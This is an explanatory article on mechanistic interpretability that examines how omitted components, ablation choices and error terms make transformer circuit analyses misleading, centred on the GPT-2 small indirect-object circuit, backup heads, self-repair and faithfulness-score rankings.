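# How Incomplete Coverage of a Model's Computation Misleads Interpretability

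## The parts of a transformer and the ways an analysis can leave them out

Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal parts of a neural network contribute to its output, what each part computes, and how the results combine. Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind language models such as GPT and Claude. Researchers typically explain one behaviour by identifying a small set of parts and describing their role in it. They support the explanation with experiments in which they alter those parts and measure the output.

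Such an explanation almost never covers the whole computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), puts incompleteness first among the limits of mechanistic analysis, because researchers can find one real causal pathway and miss others that serve the same behaviour. The *coverage* of an analysis is the share of the model's computation that the analysis represents by parts whose inputs and outputs it tracks. An *omitted part* is any component or signal outside that share. Some omissions are harmless, but others hide a mechanism that the model uses, or lead researchers to report one that it does not use.

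### How a transformer computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From then on each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and in the standard design each layer has an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Both blocks take the residual stream as input and add their output to it:

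h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the vector at each position into logits.

Because the blocks only add to the residual stream, its value at any depth equals the original token vector plus the sum of all block outputs so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this fact. The stream does no processing of its own, so a late layer can use what an early layer added, however many layers lie between them. Additivity also lets researchers speak of "the contribution" of a single component.

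The attention block moves information between token positions. It contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and their outputs add up too. GPT-2 small, a much-studied language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. A head has two parts. The query-key (QK) part compares the current position with itself and each earlier one and turns the results into weights that sum to one, the attention pattern. The output-value (OV) part is a fixed linear map that determines what the head copies from a position once the weight is given. If A(t,s) is the weight that position t gives to position s, the head's output at t is

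output(t) = Σₛ A(t,s) · W_OV · h(s)

Which positions a head attends to can be analyzed separately from what it copies. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment they call freezing the attention patterns, in which the model runs once to record every attention pattern, then runs again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. If the transformer has only attention blocks and we ignore normalization, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

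An MLP processes each position separately. One matrix expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, the neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. A nonlinear function σ then acts on each neuron, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original size:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Because an MLP is nonlinear, its output for the sum of two inputs is generally not the sum of its outputs for each. Researchers therefore can't divide an MLP's output among the earlier components as simply as they can divide the content an attention head copies.

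Diagrams often leave out normalization, which brings the vector to a standard scale before each block and again before the unembedding. The Llama 3 models do this by dividing each entry by the root mean square of all the entries, so the divisor depends on every component that has added to the vector. Elhage and colleagues omit normalization from their equations because neighbouring weights can absorb everything except this variable scaling. They also study models without MLPs, which they describe as a major weakness of the work.

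### Circuits and features

One can draw a run of the model as a graph whose nodes are computations and whose edges show which computations supply input to others. A *circuit* is a subgraph that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used attention heads as the nodes of their circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Other possible nodes include single neurons, whole layers, and directions that don't align with any single neuron. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) review the options in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* and find that each has drawbacks.

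Neurons come ready-made, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. A *feature* is a direction or learned unit in the model's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. Models appear to hold more features than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap and the raw coordinates do not reveal them. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations at one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. The training objective combines the squared reconstruction error with a penalty on the feature strengths, which keeps few features active at a time. For an activation x the result is

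x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Here the v's are the feature directions, the f's are their strengths on this input, b is a constant vector, and ε is the *error term*. The equation always holds exactly because ε is the difference between x and x̂. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that the error accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in x in Pythia-70M, a small language model.

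A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. A sparse autoencoder on the MLP's output describes that output without explaining how the MLP produced it, whereas a transcoder offers a substitute for the computation itself, since each of its features connects a pattern in the input to a vector in the output. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups transcoders with methods that replace a function, separately from methods that decompose activations. A transcoder also has an error, the difference between the true and the predicted output. Even a small error would not prove that the MLP computes its output in the same way, because training compares only the outputs.

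### Ablation, faithfulness and completeness

Researchers test whether a component matters by replacing its output and running the rest of the model. This is called *ablation*, and there are three common replacements.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, and they note that zero is an arbitrary value because later components may depend on the average output of earlier ones as a built-in constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with the component's average over a set of reference prompts. This removes only the information that varies across those prompts. For example, if a head always outputs a name but the name varies by prompt, mean ablation erases which name it is but keeps the fact that it is a name.

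Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the value that the same component takes on another prompt. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "the capital of France is" while some of its activations come from "the capital of Italy is". The experiment can locate the parts that make the difference between Paris and Rome, but it cannot locate the parts that carry the knowledge that the answer is a city, because both prompts share that knowledge.

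In each case, the measured effect is the difference between a run with the component's own value and a run with the replacement. A component's effect size is therefore always relative to the replacement.

The same operation serves to score a whole circuit. Let m be a measure of the behaviour, for instance the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Write m(M) for the full model M, m(∅) for the model with every node ablated, and m(C) for the model with everything outside the circuit C ablated. *Faithfulness*, in the form that Marks and colleagues use, is

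faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In a hypothetical example, the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model scores 0.5, and the circuit alone scores 3.3. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, compared with an ideal of 1.

A circuit can score high on faithfulness without containing everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them to succeed. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that names only one misses half of the mechanism. They therefore add a second criterion, *completeness*, which requires that for every subset K of the circuit, the circuit and the full model perform similarly after K is removed from both. An explanation that names only the first circuit fails this test when K is that whole circuit, because removing K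 leaves the explanation empty while the full model can still use the second circuit.

The number of subsets grows exponentially, so nobody can check them all, and more recent work often checks only one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) defines completeness by the formula above with the circuit's complement in place of C. The ideal score is then 0, meaning that no performance remains once the circuit is removed. Up to scaling, this is the older criterion with K equal to the entire circuit. It exposes the twin circuits, but it can miss a backup that shares a step with the circuit. Suppose both routes begin with the same head, and the proposed circuit consists of that head and the first route. Ablating the circuit disables the shared head, so both routes fail and the score is a perfect 0. Only a smaller K that excludes the shared head would reveal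 the second route.

### Four ways to leave something out

Researchers can *exclude a part from the search*, meaning that they never intervene on it and it runs as usual in every experiment. Wang and colleagues did this with the MLPs, the normalization and the embeddings of GPT-2 small. The score of a circuit of attention heads then measures how well the heads perform together with the intact excluded parts. This supports the claim that the heads matter, but not that they perform the task by themselves. An excluded MLP may prepare the information a head copies or transform the head's output, and either contribution would count toward the circuit's score.

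They can also *hold a part at its observed value*, as with frozen attention patterns or a frozen normalization divisor. On the prompt in question nothing is distorted, because the value is the true one. What disappears is the reason for the value. Let a head's output be A·v, an attention weight times a copied vector, and let some earlier signal change a little. To first order the output changes by

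A·Δv + v·ΔA

and freezing the pattern deletes the second term. An input that acts only by redirecting the head's attention then receives a contribution of exactly zero. The conclusion holds on a condition, "given that the head looked here", and it may fail as soon as an intervention would have made the head look somewhere else.

Ablating a part means *replacing it with a stand-in value*, which disturbs the model. The stand-in may still carry useful information, in which case the supposedly switched-off parts keep contributing to the circuit's performance. The mix of real and substituted activations may also be one that never occurs in normal use, making the remaining parts behave in ways they otherwise would not. Any conclusion about a circuit depends on which stand-in was used.

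Finally, researchers can *collect a part in an error term*, ε. The features and the error term together add up to the true activation, and researchers can measure how much of the output passes through ε. But this gives only the size of the error term's influence, not a description of it, and Sharkey and colleagues object that error nodes contain "everything else". A reader who follows only the labelled features through such a graph misses whatever passes through the error nodes and can't tell where the gaps are.

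A single study can combine several of these. When Arora and colleagues rank MLP neurons by importance, they hold the attention patterns, the normalization divisor and part of the MLP's nonlinearity at their observed values. When they test the resulting circuit, they return to the original model and mean-ablate the neurons outside the circuit. The search and the test therefore cover different parts of the computation, and a statement about the coverage of one does not automatically apply to the other. The circuits have no error term because they are made up of the model's own neurons.

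### A sum with one term missing

The smallest case is an output Y = A + B, where A is 3, B is 2, and Y is therefore 5, but researchers track only A. A transformer's logit is also a sum once the last normalization divisor is fixed, taken over all the components that added to the residual stream.

If they report that A produces the output, they overstate its share, which is 3 out of 5. This is a *spurious finding*, a mechanism that the intact model does not use, or does not use in the way reported. If they instead use an equally good measurement of A to report that A contributes 3 and that 2 remain unexplained, their account is true but insufficient to predict Y. B is then a *missing finding*, a mechanism that the model uses and the analysis does not show.

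Overstatement can be harder to spot. Suppose B happens to be two thirds of A on every test prompt. A formula that predicts Y from A alone will then fit perfectly, with a coefficient of 5/3 on A, but it will fail on any prompt where the ratio differs.

If B responds to A, setting A to zero might raise B from 2 to 4, so the output falls only from 5 to 4. A's direct contribution is 3, but removing A lowers the output by only 1. Both figures are correct because they measure different things. Researchers who don't observe B can't explain the difference, and could easily conclude from the second figure that A hardly matters.

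The harm depends on the size of the omitted part, on whether that part only adds to the result or changes what the tracked part does, and on what the researchers claim. Computer security researchers have met the same problem in programs that call code their tracking tools cannot observe. For a circuit or a graph of features, the question is when an omission makes a partial explanation false even for the part it describes.

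## Attention heads left out of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In 2022 Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for one narrow task in GPT-2 small. Researchers have used it as a test case ever since, and what it left out is now well documented.

In indirect-object identification, GPT-2 small receives a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject, and his name occurs twice. The usual score is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Over 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates, this difference averages 3.56, and the indirect object gets the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the repeated one and giving the other. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads in seven groups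 do roughly this.

They found the heads by path patching. They ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced one head's output with its value on a prompt with three unrelated names. The replacement could act only on a chosen destination, and only by routes that avoid other attention heads. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head mattered to that destination. They started with the logits as the destination, then used the heads they had just found, and so on toward the input.

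| Group | Heads | Token position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | just after the first "John" | copy information about "John" one token forward |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | produce the same signal with help from the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | last token | use the signal to lower the name movers' attention to "John" |
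| Name movers | 3 | last token | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | last token | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | last token | replace the name movers when those are ablated |

The name movers carry out the final step. On average they put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, and their OV part copies whichever name they attend to. Which name they copy therefore depends on their queries, which the S-inhibition heads change. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

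This account led to a correct prediction. If the model excludes a name because it is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model gave the subject a higher probability than the indirect object rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent.

The circuit kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference when all other heads were mean-ablated and every MLP ran as usual. The model needs the MLPs for this task. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

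Faithfulness was also a poor guide to what the circuit lacked. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit differed by 0.46. The 26-head circuit did well on completeness tests that removed random subsets or whole groups of heads from both the circuit and the model. But a search for the most damaging subsets found some whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference.

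### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. Most groups in the circuit contained several similar heads, so they ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any others like them. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They repeated the path patching in the ablated model, found other heads that now raised the logit of the correct name, and added the eight strongest to the circuit. In the intact model, only four of these eight behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names, and the remaining two copy the subject.

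A search that ablates one head at a time is bad at finding backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that, on their prompts, ablating the name movers lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two separate ablations. When they ranked the remaining heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, a backup head outranked a non-backup head about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When they instead ranked heads by how much that effect grew after the name movers were ablated, the figure was 94 percent.

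This second ranking also improved the circuit. Gong and colleagues compared how much the model and a circuit each lose when the name movers are removed. The two losses differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to it cut the difference to 0.24, slightly better than the published circuit's 0.30.

Compensation of this kind, called self-repair, also occurs outside GPT-2 small. Researchers measure it by comparing a component's *direct effect* with its *total effect*. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to a logit while everything else stays the same. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the component and let later components respond. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and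 layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect the damage to spread and make it larger. When they ablated middle layers, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLPs that normally push down the leading answer and now did so less.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B shows the effect despite being trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

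Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of repair after an ablation as

self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and measuring the head's contribution by ablation alone underestimates it by that amount.

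Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text in several model families. Repair was common but incomplete on average, and it varied so much from token to token that they doubted any single mechanism could explain it. Some of it requires no response from any head or MLP, because removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller and the last normalization step then scales up everything that remains. By their rough estimate, this accounts for perhaps 30 percent of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons that cancel earlier output. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3x.

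Rushing and Nanda think circuit discovery can still work despite a good deal of this repair. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even when ablation understates their effect, and mistakes should mainly involve borderline cases. But they add that repair may be nearly complete on narrow tasks such as the indirect-object task, where the three heads that do most to produce the answer looked almost dispensable when ablated together.

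If the backup heads were idle until an ablation, a circuit without them would describe the intact model correctly and be wrong only about ablated runs. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these heads are already active in the intact model. Their experiments weakened a signal in steps instead of deleting it. On a true-or-false task in four larger models, 68 of 81 later units responded roughly in proportion to the amount removed, with no sign of a threshold at which a unit switched on. Most of them counteracted the signal. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also responded proportionally, and all seven counteracted the signal. On this reading, the opposition that ablation releases was already present in the intact model.

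The figures from Gong and colleagues partly agree, because the backups already contribute 0.57 before any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in ordinary runs of other models. Neighbouring layers partly cancelled each other's output in five of seven model families, but GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions. Three of the ten heads also failed to follow the proportional rule. It seems safe to include the backups in an account of the intact model, but less safe to say that one rule covers all of them.

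### Different groups that can do the same job

Backup heads share most of their inputs with the heads they replace, but some alternatives are much more distinct. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subnetworks that each reach perfect accuracy on the indirect-object task but share only 4.1 percent of their combined parts. Either one alone would pass an accuracy test, as would either of the twin circuits that Wang and colleagues imagined.

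Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives among single neurons. The test used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the answer is Scar and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons, few enough that all 4,096 subsets can be tested, and replaced their values with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this put the intermediate answer ahead of the right one in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did.

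The full group was rarely necessary, and a subset of one to eight neurons was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. This happened in 3 of 10 cases in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. It seemed to depend on the model's confidence. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data.

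This is weaker evidence of redundancy than two complete circuits would be. When the right answer leads only narrowly, many small changes can reverse the result, and a group of neurons that can change an answer may not be able to produce one. Most of the 12 neurons also had strong individual effects, so the group leaves out neurons that matter only in combination.

Comparing a group of neurons with random ones also doesn't establish what the group does. In a separate experiment, Yavuz picked 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B whose removal cut the right answer's lead by 27 percent on questions about capital cities, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. But the chosen neurons had nearly the same values on every question, and swapping in their values from other questions changed almost nothing. The model depended on these neurons even though they carried nothing specific to a particular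 capital, such as Paris.

### Prompts on which the model is wrong

Accuracy and average logit difference both reward a circuit for giving the right name. GPT-2 small gives the wrong one on a little under 1 percent of prompts, and an explanation of how it chooses between names should cover those prompts too. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this by splitting the prompts according to whether the full model answers correctly. The choice, for the model or a circuit, is whichever of the two names has the higher logit. They then measure

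A_ok = the share of prompts the model gets right on which the circuit makes the same choice

A_err = the share of prompts the model gets wrong on which the circuit makes the same choice

There are only two names to choose from, so if the model picks the wrong one and the circuit disagrees, the circuit has picked the right one. This still counts as a failure, because the circuit is meant to explain the model, not to do the task well.

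Their pool of 100,000 test prompts contained 884 errors. They scored the circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the other prompts. They tested the 26-head circuit and three circuits found by algorithms. ACDC deletes connections one by one as long as the model's output barely changes, EAP-IG ranks connections with gradients, and Edge Pruning trains an on-off gate for each connection. The results under mean ablation were as follows.

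| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement on correct prompts | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (three runs) | 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The manual circuit agrees with the model on almost 99 percent of prompts but misses about 85 percent of the model's errors. The model makes so few errors that missing most of them barely lowers the average agreement. Faithfulness above 1 means that a circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. The ACDC and Edge Pruning circuits score above 1, so the parts these methods removed were, on balance, weakening the model's preference for the right name.

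The shortfall on errors comes partly from how rare errors were during the search. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but agreement on prompts the model answered correctly fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent. An explicit reward for right answers does not explain the shortfall, because all three algorithms tried to match the model's whole output distribution, including its wrong answers.

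Circuits can reproduce errors poorly even when errors are common. Gemma-2 2B answered 38 percent of the search examples wrong on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A circuit with 1 percent of the connections reproduced 80.3 percent of the correct choices but only 54.4 percent of the wrong ones. On a task about completing Python documentation, however, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers. The scores also depend on which values replace the activations outside the circuit. With resample ablation, the manual indirect-object circuit reproduces 40.6 percent of errors but loses 8.8 percent of the correct answers.

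The errors may simply be close calls. A model tends to be wrong when the two names have similar logits, and even a slight disturbance from ablation can then change its answer. If that were the reason, a circuit should lose equally close correct answers just as often. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a prompt that the model answered correctly and whose margin between the top two answers was the same to within 0.1 logits.

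On some other tasks, the objection was largely right. For Llama-3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2 percent of the connections agreed with the model on 80.0 percent of all correct prompts but on only 46.7 percent of the matched ones, which is lower than the 54.9 percent of errors it reproduced. On the indirect-object task, where 805 of the 884 errors found a match, the gap remained for every circuit and every kind of ablation tested. Matching shrank the EAP-IG gap under mean ablation from 57 points to 40, but it hardly changed the results for the manual circuit, which agreed with the model on 94.9 percent of correct prompts and 14.8 percent of errors. A random disturbance near the boundary would flip answers in both directions, whereas this circuit keeps nearly all of the narrow successes and turns most of the narrow failures into successes.

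### What the missing heads do

This one-sided loss suggests that some ablated heads push the prediction toward the subject on particular prompts. To find them, Zhang and colleagues kept the 26 heads and searched for additions. Each candidate restored one head at one kind of position, such as head 3 of layer 0 at the indirect object. With 144 heads and 25 kinds of position, there were 3,574 usable candidates. The researchers used gradients to select promising ones, then tested those on the training prompts. The scoring rewarded each reproduced error and penalized lost correct answers and size.

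The search selected 63 rules. On 26,000 held-out prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct prompts fell by 0.41 points, from 99.34 to 98.93 percent. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the 225 errors but lost 106 correct answers. On 5,200 fresh prompts, agreement on correct prompts fell by 0.85 points, exceeding the preset limit of half a point. The manual circuit has 26 heads at one position each, so a circuit that also reproduces most of the errors is more than three times as large.

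Two controls indicate that the restored heads must carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong. The first tested whether restoring that many heads helps regardless of which ones they are, because less of the model is ablated. Random additions with a matching structure did help, but they reached only 17.3 to 41.3 percent agreement on errors, with a median of 29.3. The second tested whether the larger circuit just favors the subject on every prompt. Zhang and colleagues added a constant to the subject's logit in the original circuit, large enough to eliminate the same number of correct answers, and this reproduced only 20.4 percent of the errors.

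Zhang and colleagues traced two computations behind the 137 recovered errors, one of which involves the object being given. For the prompt "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is Sara, but the model answers Courtney. Restored heads bring information from the word "bone" to the S-inhibition heads and change how those heads use the information about the repeated name. The name movers then receive different queries and attend more to Courtney. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted only this altered S-inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts.

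Replacing the information the heads picked up from the object with what they would have picked up from "snack" restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. Repeating the swap with the S-inhibition output held fixed removed 68 of those corrections. In the other 39, the object must have some influence by another route. The experiments do not show which property of a bone or a snack matters.

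The other computation changes how the right name is represented before the name movers use it. Five heads in the first layer act at the position of the indirect object, and later MLPs transform what they add, which alters the keys that the name movers compare with their queries. The name movers then attend less to the right name and the negative name movers attend more to it, which both lower its lead. Transplanting these keys alone into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while transplanting the keys at other positions reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, either computation's effect is enough on its own for at least 18 of the errors.

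The 26-head circuit already included two of the five early heads as duplicate-token heads, but only at the second occurrence of the subject. Their output at the indirect object was ablated like everything else. A list of heads can therefore overstate coverage when the same head does different things at different positions.

The omission also affects the description of the included heads. Wang and colleagues say the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the subject, which is right for most prompts. But on prompts like the one about the bone, information from outside the circuit changes these heads' output so that the model predicts the subject. The larger circuit includes that influence but still misses 56 of the 225 errors. It also leaves the MLPs intact and unexplained, including those that help produce the altered keys.

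## What stands in for the omitted parts when circuits are scored

A circuit can't run by itself, because its parts read the whole residual stream, including what components outside the circuit have added. To score a circuit, researchers must choose something to replace the omitted components' outputs. Suppose a retained head receives R + O in the intact model, where R comes from other retained components and O from omitted ones. In the test it receives R′ + S, where S is the replacement for O. R′ differs from R because the earlier retained components also received changed inputs.

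In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term *context distortion* for this change in the conditions under which a circuit computes. A circuit's score then depends both on how much of the relevant computation it contains and on how well that computation works with the stand-in values.

Even when the stand-ins come from real prompts, they can combine into activations that no real prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the model's activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1. If an experiment takes the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both values come from real runs, but the result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Such a deviation v from the original activation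 h is harmless if the next weight matrix W maps v to zero, because then W(h + v) = Wh. In the cases that Grant and colleagues call pernicious, the deviation activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

It is unclear how often that happens in real models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted silent pathways in four language models and then trained interventions to change the models' answers. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100 percent of the successful interventions worked mainly through the planted pathways when these pushed single neurons outside their usual range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on such out-of-range activity, but in Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30 percent for one kind of trained intervention on subject-verb agreement. The low figures may miss some cases,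 because the detector was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. They also may not carry over to circuit tests, which replace most of the model, because these interventions changed the residual stream at only one position and layer.

### Scores that move with the stand-in

Researchers have known for some time that circuit scores are fragile. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two the same. The studies differed, for example, in the stand-in value and in whether they replaced a component's whole output or only what it sends along one connection.

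Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which had kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference in its original test. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Replacing single connections instead of whole outputs gave higher scores, and the version closest to the original hypothesis had a median well above 100 percent. Computing the percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave a much higher result than averaging the logit differences first and then computing the percentage.

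Miller and colleagues compiled a tiny transformer from a known program, and it shows why there may be no single correct score. At each position, the program outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection carries information to an attention head, which uses only the part that encodes token positions. Positions are the same on every prompt, so resample ablation leaves this part intact and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes it, which makes the connection essential. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the truth when testing three search algorithms that used resampling, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead treated the resampling circuit as the truth and ran all three algorithms on connections, each recovered it perfectly. Researchers have to decide whether finding the positions is part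 of the task, because otherwise the answer depends on which ablation they happen to use.

The replacement for the omitted parts can also change which circuit scores best. Zhang and colleagues scored the same four indirect-object circuits with three different replacements, including constants they trained to keep the output close to the full model's.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Trained constants |
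|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Edge Pruning is furthest from the ideal of 1 under mean ablation and closest under resampling, while the manual circuit drops from second place to last. The comparison is not quite even, because Zhang and colleagues used resampling scores to choose the sizes of the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits. The same problem arises in practice when researchers select and test a circuit with the same stand-in, which gives that circuit an advantage.

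The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports scores for several replacements side by side. This shows how the scores depend on the replacement, but it doesn't establish which circuit to trust when the scores disagree.

### How the worse of two circuits can score higher

If a new stand-in raised or lowered every score by the same amount, researchers could still use the scores to choose between circuits. Geng and colleagues tested whether changing the stand-in can lead researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They compared circuits of equal size, so neither had the advantage of containing more of the model.

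Their main faithfulness score is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

F(C) = −(average KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the circuit's)

The best possible value is 0. They computed F on 100 validation prompts under resample, mean or zero ablation. As a check, they used 100 other prompts to measure

Q(C) = the share of answers on which the circuit, under resample ablation, agrees with the intact model

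Q always uses resampling, whichever ablation F uses. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower, F *misranks* the pair when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

An invented model shows how this can happen. It answers yes if y is positive and no if y is negative, where

y = 3·s·g + c

One part computes 3·s·g, where s is +1 on prompts that call for yes and −1 on prompts that call for no. A background part supplies g, which is 1 on every prompt. A third part supplies c, a rough cue that is +1 or −1 and agrees with s on 70 percent of prompts. The model's answer always follows s because 3·s·g has size 3 and c has size 1. Circuit B keeps only the part that computes 3·s·g, and circuit W keeps only the cue. For simplicity, F is the negative of the average distance between the circuit's output and y.

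Under zero ablation, g becomes 0, so B outputs 0 on every prompt. The model's y differs from 0 by 4 when s and c agree and by 2 when they don't, so F(B) = −(0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2) = −3.4. W outputs the cue c, which always differs from y by 3, so W scores higher than B, with F(W) = −3.0.

Under resampling, g comes from another prompt and is still 1, so B gives the model's answer every time. In W, a value of +3 or −3 from an unrelated prompt outweighs the cue, so W agrees with the model only half the time if yes and no are equally common. B contains the computation that determines the answer, but this computation depends on a background signal that zero ablation removes. W scores higher under zero ablation only because it doesn't depend on that signal.

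### Misranking in edited and discovered circuits

Geng and colleagues looked for such reversals on ten tasks in small models with known mechanisms and on four in pretrained language models: the indirect-object task, "greater-than" (completing an end year that must be later than the start year), Python documentation, and acronyms. For each task, they took a published circuit and replaced some of its parts with the same number from outside it, changing anywhere from a single part to 75 percent of the circuit. No search algorithm had produced these circuits, so any misranking had to come from the scoring.

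On the four pretrained-model tasks, F misranked 4.4 to 7.8 percent of pairs of edited circuits under resampling. On the greater-than task, the rate rose from 4.4 percent under resampling to 6.2 percent under mean ablation and 53.4 percent under zero ablation. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the higher-scoring circuit's Q was 25.5 points lower on average. Of the 30 circuits with half their connections swapped, 26 scored higher than the published circuit despite having a lower Q.

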